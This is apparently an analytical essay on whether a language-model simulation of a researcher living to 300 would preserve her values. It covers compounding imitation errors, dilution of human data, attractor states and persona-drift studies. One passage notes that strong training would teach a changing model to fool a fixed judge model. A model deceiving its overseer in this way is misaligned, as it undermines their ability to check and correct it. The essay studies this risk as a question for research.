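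Even with better methods, the operator would also have to decide which edits count as improvements, because there are no right answers for how a woman of 250 should feel about promises. Fan and colleagues didn't face this choice because their model worked on maths problems and could identify improvements using the right answers.

### The rule that changes her

The rule for updating the model's weights partly determines who the researcher becomes. Training on her whole diary reinforces whatever she already tends to write, including what she wrote when she was tired and unfair. Training only on days when her research went well would favour any habit that helps research. Keeping a promise to a stranger seldom helps and sometimes takes an afternoon, so she would probably become worse at keeping such promises. An operator could instead train her each night on a statement of the values she had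 at 40. She would very likely still profess them at 300, but this would not be evidence about the real woman.

Byrnes raises a more general version of this problem in a separate discussion. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world, where they would have to build new sciences for thousands of years without help. He thinks today's language models could not do this. If it were possible, he argues, their weights would have to change, and something would have to choose which new ideas to keep. Keeping whatever seemed right would let mistakes accumulate. In his view, only a rule that judges ideas by how well they serve some objective could work indefinitely. Over subjective centuries, the influence of the original human text would shrink until everything the models did came from that rule.

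The claim is about inventing whole sciences, which is more than the researcher needs to do, but the arithmetic of dilution applies to her as well. If a year of updates removes a fraction r of the influence that human data had at the start of the year, the share left after t years is

(1 − r)ᵗ

If the original influence shrinks by 1% a year, about 7% of it is left after 260 years. At 0.1% a year, 77% is left. Nobody has measured the rate for a run like this, and influence may not be a single quantity that shrinks steadily. Byrnes's conclusion holds for any rate above zero if the run is long enough, but whether it matters by age 300 depends on the rate.

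An obvious remedy is to keep training the model on the original human data. One researcher who debated the point with Byrnes suggested mixing training in good character into the updates throughout, so that its share never falls to zero. If a fraction c of each year's updates reflects the original human data, the human share approaches c instead of zero. With r at 1% and c at 20%, the human share would be about 26% when the imitated researcher reached 300.

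Byrnes doubts that the reminders would keep their meaning. As he understands it, character training works because people who write "I will be honest" usually go on to be honest, and models learn this pattern from human text. If people had always followed those words with a lie, the same training would produce liars. The further the weights move from their original state, the less reason there is to expect the words to have the intended effect. The developers could have a fixed model judge the changing one, but strong training would teach the changing model to fool the judge, and weak training might not stop it from drifting.

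The other researcher also pointed out that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. When a project they took up for good reasons starts to work against those reasons, people notice and adjust. A model that began with a good character might do the same. Byrnes didn't think anyone had described such a system in enough detail to judge, and this argument may work better for some values than for others. Someone who stops caring about strangers no longer has that motive to notice that she is neglecting them.

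A change isn't an artifact just because dilution caused it, since the real woman's early life would be diluted too. By 300, her first 40 years would be only 13% of her life, and she might remember little of them. But some of what shapes her learning would remain. Another commenter observed that people can pursue goals without becoming ruthless because they have social instincts. If a stranger's disappointment makes the researcher uncomfortable at 40, it could still do so at 300, provided her brain stays in the same condition, and she would learn the same lesson each time. In a language model, any equivalent of these instincts is a pattern learned from human text, and further training can wear it away along with everything else.

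The most direct answer to Byrnes is for the imitation to learn its update rule from people. One of his critics proposed an imitator whose only objective is to predict human behaviour over longer and longer periods, and which therefore has to learn as humans learn. It could actually change its weights, using a rule inferred from human examples. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if the designers started with a family of learning programs that included the human one. The critic conceded that imitating a person faithfully for 1,000 years may be hard.

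## How errors build up when the imitation continues its own output

By age 300, most of what the simulated researcher has to remember is text the model wrote, including its mistakes, whichever memory system the operator chooses.

Suppose that one day the model has her ignore a letter from a stranger she had promised to advise. The real woman would almost never do this, but the model gives it a small probability, and over enough days some unlikely events will happen. The ignored letter then becomes part of the history used to predict the next day. Her real records contain few days like this, so the model has less relevant data and is more likely to get the next day wrong too. A month later she may have a reputation for unreliability and fewer people asking for her help, a situation even further from anything in her records.

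Roboticists call this problem compounding errors. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, a small mistake can move a robot into a position that its human demonstrators rarely visited, where it is likely to make another.

### One error in a million

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) calculated how far these errors can build up. Let ε be the chance that the imitator makes a wrong decision on a given day, judged on days from the real person's life, and let T be the number of days in the run. If an error had no effect on later days, the expected number of errors would be Tε. With the feedback loop, it can be as high as T²ε, because a run that is still on course goes wrong with an average probability of ε on each of the T days, and the damage can last for up to T days.

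One decision a day for 300 years makes T = 109,500. If ε is one in a million, Tε is about 0.1, so most runs would contain no errors. T²ε is about 12,000 bad days, or almost 33 years.

Real cases can come close to this limit. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

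T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

The same formula applies if the model copies a yes-or-no trait from each day to the next and each copy has a chance ε of flipping it. For the researcher, the trait might be whether she regards a promise to a stranger as binding.

| Chance of error per day | Expected bad days without compounding | With copying | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 600 | 1,200 |
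| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 5,600 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 | 32,500 | 109,500 (every day) |

The averages obscure a large difference between runs. At an error rate of one in a million, about 90% of runs never flip. The other 10% have about 54,000 bad days each, or 147 years, because only a second mistake can undo the first. An operator who ran the simulation once would probably see no change in the woman, but might see her change her mind suddenly and permanently.

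One decision a day is also too low a count for a language model, which makes a choice at every token, or nearly 3 billion choices over 300 years. With that many choices, the bound rules nothing out unless the error rate per token is below about one in 3 billion.

But people usually recover from their lapses, and an imitator may have learned how they do it. The researcher might feel guilty about the letter, answer it late and be back to normal within a week. Ross and colleagues prove a smaller bound for such cases, uTε, where u is the most bad days that one error can cause if the real person takes over afterwards. If u is seven days and ε is one in a million, the bound is less than one bad day in 300 years. But here ε has to be the error rate on the days the imitation itself reaches. An imitator trained only on the researcher's real life could err very rarely on her real days and much more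 often on days that follow its own mistakes.

### Nobody to correct her

The standard way to make an imitator accurate on the days it reaches is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. The imitator acts for a while, and an expert states the right action for each situation that came up. The developers add those answers to the training data, retrain the imitator on all of it, and repeat the process. Ross and colleagues used DAgger to teach programs to steer in a racing game, where a person supplied the right steering, and to play *Super Mario Bros.*, where a planning program supplied the right moves.

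A good driver can say how to steer from almost any position on a track, including positions she would never get into. No one can correct the simulated researcher this way after age 122, because no person is known to have lived longer. The imitator that asks for help has the same problem. Correction is hard even before 122, because a 90-year-old woman knows what being 90 is like but hasn't lived through the 50 simulated years that led to the researcher's decision.

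A robot can also limit this buildup without an expert's help by predicting several actions at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) explains that this gives errors fewer chances to feed back. If the model wrote the researcher's life a year at a time, there would be 260 chances instead of about 95,000. That comparison assumes the error rate stays the same, but a year is much harder to predict than a day.

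The same work proves that an imitator can get the benefit by basing each action on an older situation instead of the latest one, so that recent mistakes have less influence. If the researcher's decisions depend only on what had happened up to a year ago, a mistake from last week can't mislead her, but she also can't use anything she has learned in the past year.

### When long runs stay accurate

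Behaviour cloning means training a model to predict an expert's actions from recorded examples. In more recent theoretical work, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found that the usual training objective for behaviour cloning, maximising the sum of log p(a | h), can prevent errors from compounding.

The argument is simplest for a person who always does the same thing in the same circumstances. Until the imitation first departs from her behaviour, the two have identical histories, so the first departure must happen in a situation she also faced. Her records therefore contain the information needed to judge how likely the imitation is to depart from her at any point in the run.

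The guarantee says that, except with probability δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n

where N is the number of candidate models, n is the number of complete lives in the training data, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance. This is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they have nothing in common. With a million candidates, 10,000 lives and δ at 1%, the distance is at most 0.004. The length of the lives doesn't appear in the formula. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators did no worse at long tasks than at short ones.

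The theorem needs complete examples as long as the run, so it guarantees nothing past age 122, by which all the records end. The result is also weaker for people whose behaviour involves chance. If every day counts equally towards the total, the number of example lives needed can again grow with the square of their length.

Foster and colleagues also assume that one of the candidate models matches the person exactly. If Byrnes is right that a model with fixed weights can't reproduce how people learn, none of them does. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that in some such cases the best available model is very close to the truth, but next-token prediction selects a different one, whose squared distance from the truth grows in proportion to the sequence's length. If the best model's squared distance is 0.000001,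 the selected model's could be roughly 0.1 after 109,500 steps.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*. Nearly all writers produce long strings of fair coin tosses, a rare few write only 1s, and a model has just one adjustable number to describe both groups. One setting describes the ordinary writers perfectly and fails only on the rare ones. Training leads to a different setting, because the first predicts so many symbols badly in each rare document that improving those predictions outweighs slightly misjudging every coin toss. Over a long document, the slight misjudgements add up until the model is clearly wrong about ordinary writers too.

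This happens even with unlimited data, and even if the model never reads its own output. A general imitator has far more weights, but it also uses one set for everyone. In principle, a few long, peculiar documents could slightly bias how it imitates everyone else. That bias would be too small to notice in an hour's conversation but large after a century.

Better training could reduce the problem. Jiang and colleagues give a practical method that, for a simple class of models, limits error growth to the square root of the length. Over 109,500 steps, errors would grow by a factor of about 330 instead of 109,500, ignoring constants. They also prove that no fast method that picks a model from the same class can do substantially better in general, assuming that some famous computer science problems are as hard as most experts believe.

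### When errors grow faster

For a robot arm, which moves by continuous amounts, errors can grow much faster than T². *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitator which responds smoothly and predictably to its current situation can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die away quickly on their own.

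The proof uses two possible worlds, each with an expert whose habits keep that world steady but would upset the other. The imitator doesn't have enough data to tell which world it is in. To match the demonstrations, it has to behave like an expert, and in one of the two worlds that makes small errors grow. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but a poor imitation. In one experiment, random movements produced larger errors than the learned policies at first and smaller ones later, because the random errors never built up.

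This theorem mostly doesn't apply to a language model. A language model chooses among discrete tokens, looks back over its history, and varies its randomness with the circumstances, while the exponential result holds only for imitators that do none of these things. When the choices are discrete, errors grow at most polynomially, as in Ross and Bagnell's bound. The theorem could still matter if the operator gave the researcher a simulated body, or stored her mood as a number that the model adjusts every day.

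Simchowitz and colleagues also show that imitators can avoid the problem if the demonstrations are varied enough. But if the world magnifies small disturbances, no method that relies on demonstrations alone can always prevent exponential errors. Human lives probably do magnify them, as the example of the missed train suggests, so divergence between runs isn't in itself a fault.

### Evidence she creates about herself

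In the errors described so far, a model does something the real person wouldn't. An ideal Bayesian imitator, such as the one based on Solomonoff induction, can produce a dramatic change without making such an error.

Suppose the records leave the imitator with an 80% weight on the hypothesis that the researcher keeps 90% of her promises to strangers, and a 20% weight on the hypothesis that she keeps 30%. The first time such a promise comes up in the run, the chance that she keeps it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%. The imitator draws an action at random and updates its weights as if the real researcher had taken it. A kept promise raises the weight on the first hypothesis to 92%. A broken one lowers it to 36%, which makes her more likely to break the next promise.

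Half a dozen promises are usually enough to settle the imitation on one hypothesis about her. She becomes consistently reliable in about 80% of runs and consistently careless in about 20%. A random draw decides which, because the imitator's predictions left open what she was like at 40. A reader of a careless run would see a woman who let somebody down, found it easier the second time and eventually stopped worrying about it, which would look like a moral decline with an obvious cause.

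The average weight across runs stays the same. After the first promise it is 0.78 × 0.923 + 0.22 × 0.364, which is still 80%, as it is at every later step. Statisticians use this property deliberately. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) describes a procedure that draws the next data point from a model's own prediction, updates the model on it and repeats. The spread of results over many such simulations measures the model's initial uncertainty. When the order of the data doesn't matter, the results match the ordinary Bayesian answer. *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) traces the argument for this to Joseph Doob's work in 1949.

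Behaviour can change even when the average weight on each hypothesis stays the same. For example, one hypothesis might be that people like her become careless after age 200. Her average behaviour would then change after that age, while the average weights would not. Real networks also aren't ideal Bayesian reasoners, so their average weights can change too. A bias that shifted an average weight by a tenth of a percentage point a year would shift it by 26 points over 260 years.

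Treating its own choices as evidence causes more trouble when the imitator lacks information that the real person had. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on her choices has no information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a 50% chance of holding it. If the model then opens box 1 and treats that choice as the expert's, it raises the chance that the prize is in box 1 to 100%, and it would have done the same for box 2 if it had opened that one.

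In a game with real boxes, finding the frog would soon correct the mistake. In a long run, the model may also generate what is in the box, and because it now predicts a prize, it will generate one. The same thing can happen with a simulated researcher whose real counterpart trusted strangers only when she had good reason to. If the simulated researcher trusts a stranger at random, the model treats her trust as evidence of a good reason and generates a stranger who is honest. After a century in which everyone she trusted proved honest, she might reasonably stop checking strangers before trusting them.

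Ortega and colleagues recommend that a model learn from the effects of its actions and never from the fact that it chose them. This would remove the false certainty about the boxes, but the model would also learn nothing about the researcher's character from her actions. She would keep 78% of her promises forever, which matches neither hypothesis about her. A real person would match one or the other, so letting each run settle on one is more lifelike. The operator would want the model to treat her actions as evidence about her but not about hidden facts in the world, and ordinary next-word prediction doesn't make that distinction.

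### Where conversations between models settle

Experiments suggest that language models conversing at length tend to settle into certain patterns of behaviour rather than wander at random. A long run reaches these patterns, called attractors, from many different starting points.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. In each debate, two copies of one model or two different models took opposite sides. The researchers converted every reply into 384 numbers that capture its meaning and style, subtracted the average for the topic, and looked at where the debates ended.

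Debates between copies started out alike and then separated as each model moved to its own region. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept commenting on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 was the most argumentative. The debates also separated when the copies had no side to defend, and when the researchers repeated some debates with different random seeds.

The models' stated opinions settled too. When copies of the same model discussed a topic without assigned sides, Grok ended up more supportive of the statement and Haiku fell below the midpoint of the scale, but neither kept moving towards an extreme. In debates between different models, some that were assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it during the debate.

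An operator who uses one model to write the researcher, her colleagues and her newspapers is in effect running a very long conversation between copies. Her views at 300 could then depend on which company's model wrote her. Using several models wouldn't simply average out their habits, because some models are more easily influenced than others. When different models debated each other, they ended on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself, but GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints and Haiku only about a quarter. Haiku's partners also began commenting on the conversation itself. A researcher played by an easily influenced model might drift towards whichever model played her best friend.

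The most famous attractor appeared in Anthropic's own tests, in which copies of Claude talked to each other with no set task. Anthropic described these tests in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model in 2025. According to Ko and Geiping, the copies in more than 90% of these conversations discussed philosophy, then thanked each other at length, and finally exchanged little more than symbols. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

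The cause is still poorly understood. The writer Scott Alexander suggests that each copy reflects the other's positive tendencies back slightly stronger. If every reply were 2% warmer than the one before, the warmth would double in 35 replies. People also encourage one another, but they get tired, have other things to do and eventually become uncomfortable with so much gratitude. A simulated life would need enough of these limits to stop a small bias from growing.

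### How assistants and simulated students drift

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift inside models. They had three openly available chatbots play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the activations for each. The difference between the average activations for the normal assistant and those for the other roles gave a direction, the Assistant Axis, which they used to track how assistant-like a model was at any moment.

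The researchers then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. The chatbots stayed close to their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user described emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI. When the researchers artificially pushed models far along the axis, some began to speak in a mystical, theatrical style, and one tended to invent a human past for itself.

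The drift depended much more on the latest message than on what had come before. The content of the user's message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. This suggests that an ordinary question can bring a chatbot back, and it is evidence against the idea that small errors steadily build up. But in these conversations, the experimenters had set the user's topic and background. In a closed run, the model also writes the messages that the imitated researcher receives, so a strange mood can spread to the people who might have brought her out of it.

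*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) studied imitated people instead of assistants. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about their school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four models rated the student's latest behaviour on an 18-item symptom scale to check whether the symptoms had changed since the start.

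This kind of drift may happen because the description of the character becomes a smaller share of the text the model reads. A 500-word description of the researcher would make up half of the text once she had written 500 words, but less than a thousandth of a full million-token window.

Reminders slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Repeating the whole description of the student cut the rate of drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder cut it by 22% to 27%. The best method cut it by 87%. It used a separate model to compare the student's recent behaviour with the ratings from the first four turns and write specific instructions for returning to them.

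That is sensible for a chat about school, because a person's ADHD doesn't fade over 28 turns. Over 260 years, it would treat every change as an error, much as nightly training on the researcher's values at 40 would. Lu and colleagues make the same tradeoff by preventing activations from going too far along the axis, which cut harmful replies to prompts designed to provoke them by nearly 60% without making the models less capable. This is a clear improvement for an assistant whose correct persona is known, but using it on an imitation of the researcher would require someone to decide in advance how far a person may change.

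### Compressing the context

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a summary cures drift by clearing away the text that caused it. They used 57 real sessions in which people had worked with AI coding agents, most of them long enough for the software to compress the context at least once. The longest session they examined closely had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps by the agent.

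The team copied the session at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, which left the original session undisturbed. A chatbot that would deny having preferences in a fresh conversation might now say it liked Python. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the normal assistant, and the team compared these scores with those given after meaningless text of the same length.

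On the session used for comparison, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The drift appeared early and then levelled off or declined slightly. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. These numbers depend heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, one judge found an average drift of 0.17 points, but five judges disagreed even about its direction. Counts of hedging and expressive words, which need no judge, did show a shift.

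Compressing the context barely changed the average drift. Over 169 compressions it changed by −0.03 points, within the 0.08 margin that the team had set in advance as too small to matter. So a summary can drop most of the words in a conversation and still pass on the manner they produced. The simulated researcher's 3,800 summaries might lose the story of the bicycle pump but keep whatever attitude she had drifted into.

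The result is somewhat reassuring, since compression didn't make drift worse. But a change too small to matter in a coding session can add up over a long life. A consistent change of 0.001 points per summary would total 3.8 points over 3,800 summaries, which is more than the whole scale. No study of 169 compressions could detect an effect that small.

An exchange of about 78 tokens brought nearly all of the models back to normal by reminding them that they were AI assistants and showing them how to format an answer. Repeating the instructions worked as well on the same questions. Drift that a few sentences can reverse is probably shallow. The equivalent for the researcher would be a note telling her who she is, which would leave that decision to whoever writes the note.

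### From hours to centuries

All of these studies cover minutes or hours, so their results shouldn't simply be multiplied up to 260 years. If drift levels off early, as Ding and colleagues found, a simulated researcher might change noticeably in her first week and then hardly at all. The hypothetical Bayesian imitator follows the same pattern, settling on one version of her after a few promises, but the coding sessions don't show that this happened there. Slow changes are also possible, and studies this short would miss them.

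Most of the drift was in manner, such as warmth, formality and willingness to state a preference. A woman can become chattier without caring less about her promises. Ko and Geiping's opinion scores come closer to values, but they record a model's answers to a questionnaire. Ding and colleagues also point out that their models were reading transcripts of other agents' work. No one has tested how far each of the 23 models would drift while continuing its own output, which is the case that matters for a run.

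The imitation may also drift in a different direction. The chatbots in these studies start as the assistant, so they can only move away from it. A chatbot playing the researcher starts as someone else, so its training might pull her towards the assistant. Over the years she could become patient, balanced and eager to help, and keep every promise she makes to a stranger. Readers would be less likely to question this artifact than if she became cruel.

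The pull may be weaker in a base model, one trained only to predict text, but some of it could already be there. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The team measured drift only in chatbots, so the results don't show whether a base model would move that way by itself.

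Base models may also have their own attractors. Ko and Geiping describe an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a model paraphrased a text, then kept paraphrasing the result. The text came to alternate between two versions, which Wang and colleagues attributed to next-token prediction reinforcing itself. Unlike a paraphrase, a diary records new events. But if the model invents those events, the researcher's third century could repeat her second in slightly different words.

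## How well simulated people change at ages that can be checked

Nobody can compare a simulated 300-year-old with a real one, but researchers have repeatedly asked the same people the same questions as they married, lost jobs or retired, and models can be checked against those answers. If models misjudge how people change between 20 and 90, we have little reason to trust what they produce for 300. Accuracy up to 90 would give us more reason to trust them, but it wouldn't be proof. The straight line and the levelling curve in the invented survey nearly agreed at 90 but were far apart at 300, so an imitation could do well at every recorded age and still be wrong at 300.

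Much of the evidence concerns personality rather than values, because psychologists have long tracked personality with standard questionnaires. These measure five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and openness to experience. Someone who became less conscientious would probably keep fewer promises, though none of the five traits measures a person's views about promises.

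### Eleven life events

The most direct test is *Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 100 personas, one for each combination of two genders, five world regions and ten personality types. A language model played each persona and rated 44 statements, such as "I am someone who is talkative", from 1 to 5. The researchers then told the persona about an event, such as losing its job in a restructuring, and asked how it felt. After replying, the model rated the 44 statements again.

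The eleven events were graduation, starting work, changing career, promotion, unemployment, retirement, a new relationship, marriage, divorce, the birth of a child and chronic illness. The main comparison covered eleven models, including GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Eleven life events and five personality traits make 55 pairs, and studies of real people have found a definite direction of change for 27 of them. People tend to become more conscientious after a promotion, for example, and more neurotic after a diagnosis of chronic illness. Across the models, the personas changed in the same direction as real people for 14 of the 27 pairs and in the opposite direction for 13, about what chance would produce. Individual models matched between 48% and 70% of the pairs. The personas changed about as often for pairs where the human studies found no definite direction as they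 did for these 27.

The models did best on starting work and promotion. They were close to chance on marriage, divorce and childbirth, and all of them got retirement wrong. Real people tend to become less conscientious after they retire, but the simulated retirees mostly became more so. Among the personas whose conscientiousness changed, 39% became less conscientious in the best model, 11.5% in the median model and none in Gemini 3 Flash.

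Of the eleven events, retirement is the one most closely tied to later life, so this failure is a bad sign for a simulation run to age 300. But the timing of the questionnaire may explain it. Each persona answered immediately after being told that today was its last day at work. Real retirees might also feel unusually organised that evening and become less so over the next few years. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the immediate response, whereas the human studies follow people for years. The models' answers could therefore be accurate for the first evening but not for the decade after it. The personas also had no stated age, so the experiment tests how models portray reactions to events more than how they portray growing older.

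To rank the models, the researchers gave each of the 27 pairs a score:

κ × S × D

κ measures how closely the ratings before and after the event agree, from 0 for chance to 1 for identical (negative values count as 0). S measures how one-sided the changes are, from 0 if as many ratings rise as fall to 1 if they all move the same way. D is 1 if the main direction of change matches the human one and 0 otherwise. A model's BFI-Adapt score is the average over the 27 pairs. Of the 14 models, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 0.348, even though it failed completely on retirement. The lowest score was 0.044.

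### Too little variety

The human research also puts the size of these changes at roughly 0.035 to 0.14 points on the five-point scale. Depending on the model, only 11.0% to 16.4% of the personas' responses fell within that range. Between 21% and 40% went in the wrong direction, and the rest were too small or too large.

This result is less damning than it looks, because the range describes the average change in a group, and individual changes vary much more widely. Suppose people's scores on a trait have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and their scores in two successive surveys correlate at 0.8. Their changes would then have a standard deviation of about 0.44 points, and only about 9% of real people would change by an amount within the range.

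The personas' changes also varied too little, which is harder to excuse. For a typical model, event and trait, the standard deviation of the changes was 0.19 points. Wang and colleagues compare this with a human range of 0.5 to 0.8, which they describe as coarse, and 99.8% of the 605 combinations of model, event and trait fell below it. Even against the more lenient figure of 0.44, the personas varied less than half as much as people would. A persona's gender and region made almost no difference to how it changed. Some people flourish after a divorce and others take years to recover, but the models changed nearly all the personas in much the same way.

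With so little variety, a thousand runs of the simulated researcher might all end with similar views about promises. An operator could easily take that agreement as evidence that the forecast was reliable.

### Questionnaire answers and choices

To check how much of the change was noise, the team had eight models complete the questionnaire twice in separate conversations with no event in between. The scores moved by an average of 0.025 to 0.080 points. With an event and a written reflection, they moved by 0.100 to 0.237 points, and every model changed more than it had without an event. Rewording the events left the direction of change the same in at least 80% of the pairs. After three unrelated questions about scheduling, the weather and office supplies, 63% to 85% of the clear changes were still in the same direction. The events therefore had an effect, though often not the one they have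 on people.

Other simulations are noisier. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses a human survey repeated after ten days, in which people's answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. When personas built with existing methods on a Qwen model were asked twice, their answers crossed it in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. Someone who treated the two Qwen runs as surveys from different times would conclude that many opinions had changed, although nothing had happened to the personas in between. On a Gemma model, most types of persona switched less often than people do, and one switched in only 0.4% of cases. A model can therefore make a simulated person's opinions look too changeable or too fixed even when no development is being simulated.

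A lasting change of character should also affect what someone does. Wang and colleagues gave the personas ten concrete decisions, two for each trait, and compared changes in their choices with changes in their questionnaire scores. The correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.105 and were clearly above zero in only three of the eight models. Real people's individual choices are also hard to predict from their traits, so a correlation near 1 would be unrealistic. But these correlations were so weak that a persona whose conscientiousness score had risen was hardly any more likely to make the conscientious choice.

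Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, found a similar gap in conversations. They surveyed simulated people about topics such as taxes and remote work, then paired them for discussion and had another model rate each pair's agreement from 1 to 5. In the model they examined most closely, agreement fell from 3.8 to 1.9 as the partners' stated preferences moved apart, as one would expect. But two partners who both strongly disliked something agreed much less than two who both liked it (2.6 against 4.8). Telling partners with opposite views to take a firm stance made them agree slightly more.

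The simulated researcher might therefore say in a questionnaire at age 300 that promises to strangers hardly matter but go on keeping them, or say that they matter but break them. In either case, the operator could find value drift or none, depending on whether they looked at her answers or her behaviour.

### A small bias over 280 years

In the typical model of the BFI-Adapt study, more personas rose than fell in agreeableness after nine of the eleven events. One of the nine was marriage, after which real people tend to become less agreeable. A tendency that may look harmless after one event could add up over the many events of a long life.

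In a hypothetical example, a model adds an unwarranted 0.05 points of agreeableness per major event, on average, and a person has two such events a decade. Agreeableness is the average of nine answers, so raising one answer by one point adds 0.11. The bias is therefore equivalent to raising one answer by one point after slightly under half of the events. Over the 28 decades between the ages of 20 and 300, the person has 56 events, and the bias adds up to 2.8 points.

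| Subjective age | Events since age 20 | Points added by the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | +0.1 |
| 60 | 8 | +0.4 |
| 90 | 14 | +0.7 |
| 170 | 30 | +1.5 |
| 300 | 56 | +2.8 |

The scale runs from 1 to 5, so 2.8 points is 70% of its length. A woman who started at 3.5 would reach the maximum at age 170 and stay there. Her diary would describe her growing kinder with every wedding, illness and change of job, and few readers would suspect an error.

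After one event, the bias is no larger than the noise in the retests. By age 90 it has grown to 0.7 points, about as much as the personas' starting scores typically differed from the average. Following simulated people through an ordinary lifespan could therefore reveal an error that a test before and after one event might miss.

The calculation assumes that every event leaves a permanent effect of the same size. If half of the accumulated effect faded before the next event, the total would never exceed 0.1 points, even after 300 years. The bias might also weaken as the score rose, or the run might settle into a stable pattern. No study has measured how such a bias accumulates. The unrelated questions about weather and office supplies show only that a shift can last through a brief change of subject.

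*Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation* (2025) probably comes closest to simulating a whole life. Each simulated year, a program draws a life event, such as a layoff or a major illness, with probabilities that depend on the person's current state. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the person's thoughts and plans, and a classifier converts the text into changes in that state. The person's memory is the last ten yearly narratives and a short summary of everything earlier.

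A design like this could measure accumulation, but its prompts also include relevant research findings, for example that highly resilient people are 20% less likely to develop depressive symptoms after losing a job. Including these findings is a sensible way to keep a simulation realistic at 45. However, it makes a realistic result at 45 weak evidence about what the model would do without them, as it would have to at 245, because there are no findings about job loss at that age.

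### Wrong from the first conversation

A simulated person can also have the wrong values before any drift begins. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. Each persona had an assigned position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from valuing survival to valuing self-expression. The personas talked in pairs about subjects such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers, and each had about six conversations. After every conversation, the system saved a summary of what was said and how it might have affected the persona's values. A separate model judged which values each persona expressed.

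| Model | Clearly expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations | Drifted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

With more lenient scoring, the best result for the first two conversations rose only to 52.5%, and drift fell to at most 2.4%. The models were especially bad at portraying people with moderate views. About 20% of the personas had balanced positions on both scales, but by the end the judge placed only 7% to 13% there, depending on the model. Personas told to argue persuasively were the most likely to misrepresent their assigned values, perhaps because the model prioritized winning the argument over staying in character.

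Giving the model more details about a person sometimes made the imitation worse. In a smaller test with 82 personas, Atif and colleagues removed details such as age, country, job and religion and left only the assigned values. The share of faithful GPT-4o personas rose to 71%. The models may have been inferring people's values from their backgrounds even when the prompt stated those values directly.

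The low rates of drift are somewhat reassuring for long runs, but six conversations are a very small part of a life. The method may understate drift, because it compares the first two conversations with a persona's whole history, which includes those two. A persona that stays the same also isn't necessarily accurate, and Atif and colleagues don't claim that their conversations reproduce how real people's values change over time.

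An error present at the start of the simulated researcher's run could easily be mistaken for drift. The earlier calculation of faithful change and model error assumed that the imitation was accurate at 40. Suppose instead that the real woman gives a promise to a stranger a weight of 1, while her imitation gives it 0.6 on the first day of the run and 0.2 at age 300. Someone who compared the final transcript with the real woman would see a fall of 0.8 and might attribute all of it to 260 years of experience, although half of it was there when the run began.

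### Predicting what people said later

The personas in the life-event study were invented, so they couldn't be compared with real individuals. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, traits declined too steeply with age, but the 600 personas were separate people, so the curve shows how a model portrays each age, not how it would age one person. Surveys that follow the same people over several years allow a better test.

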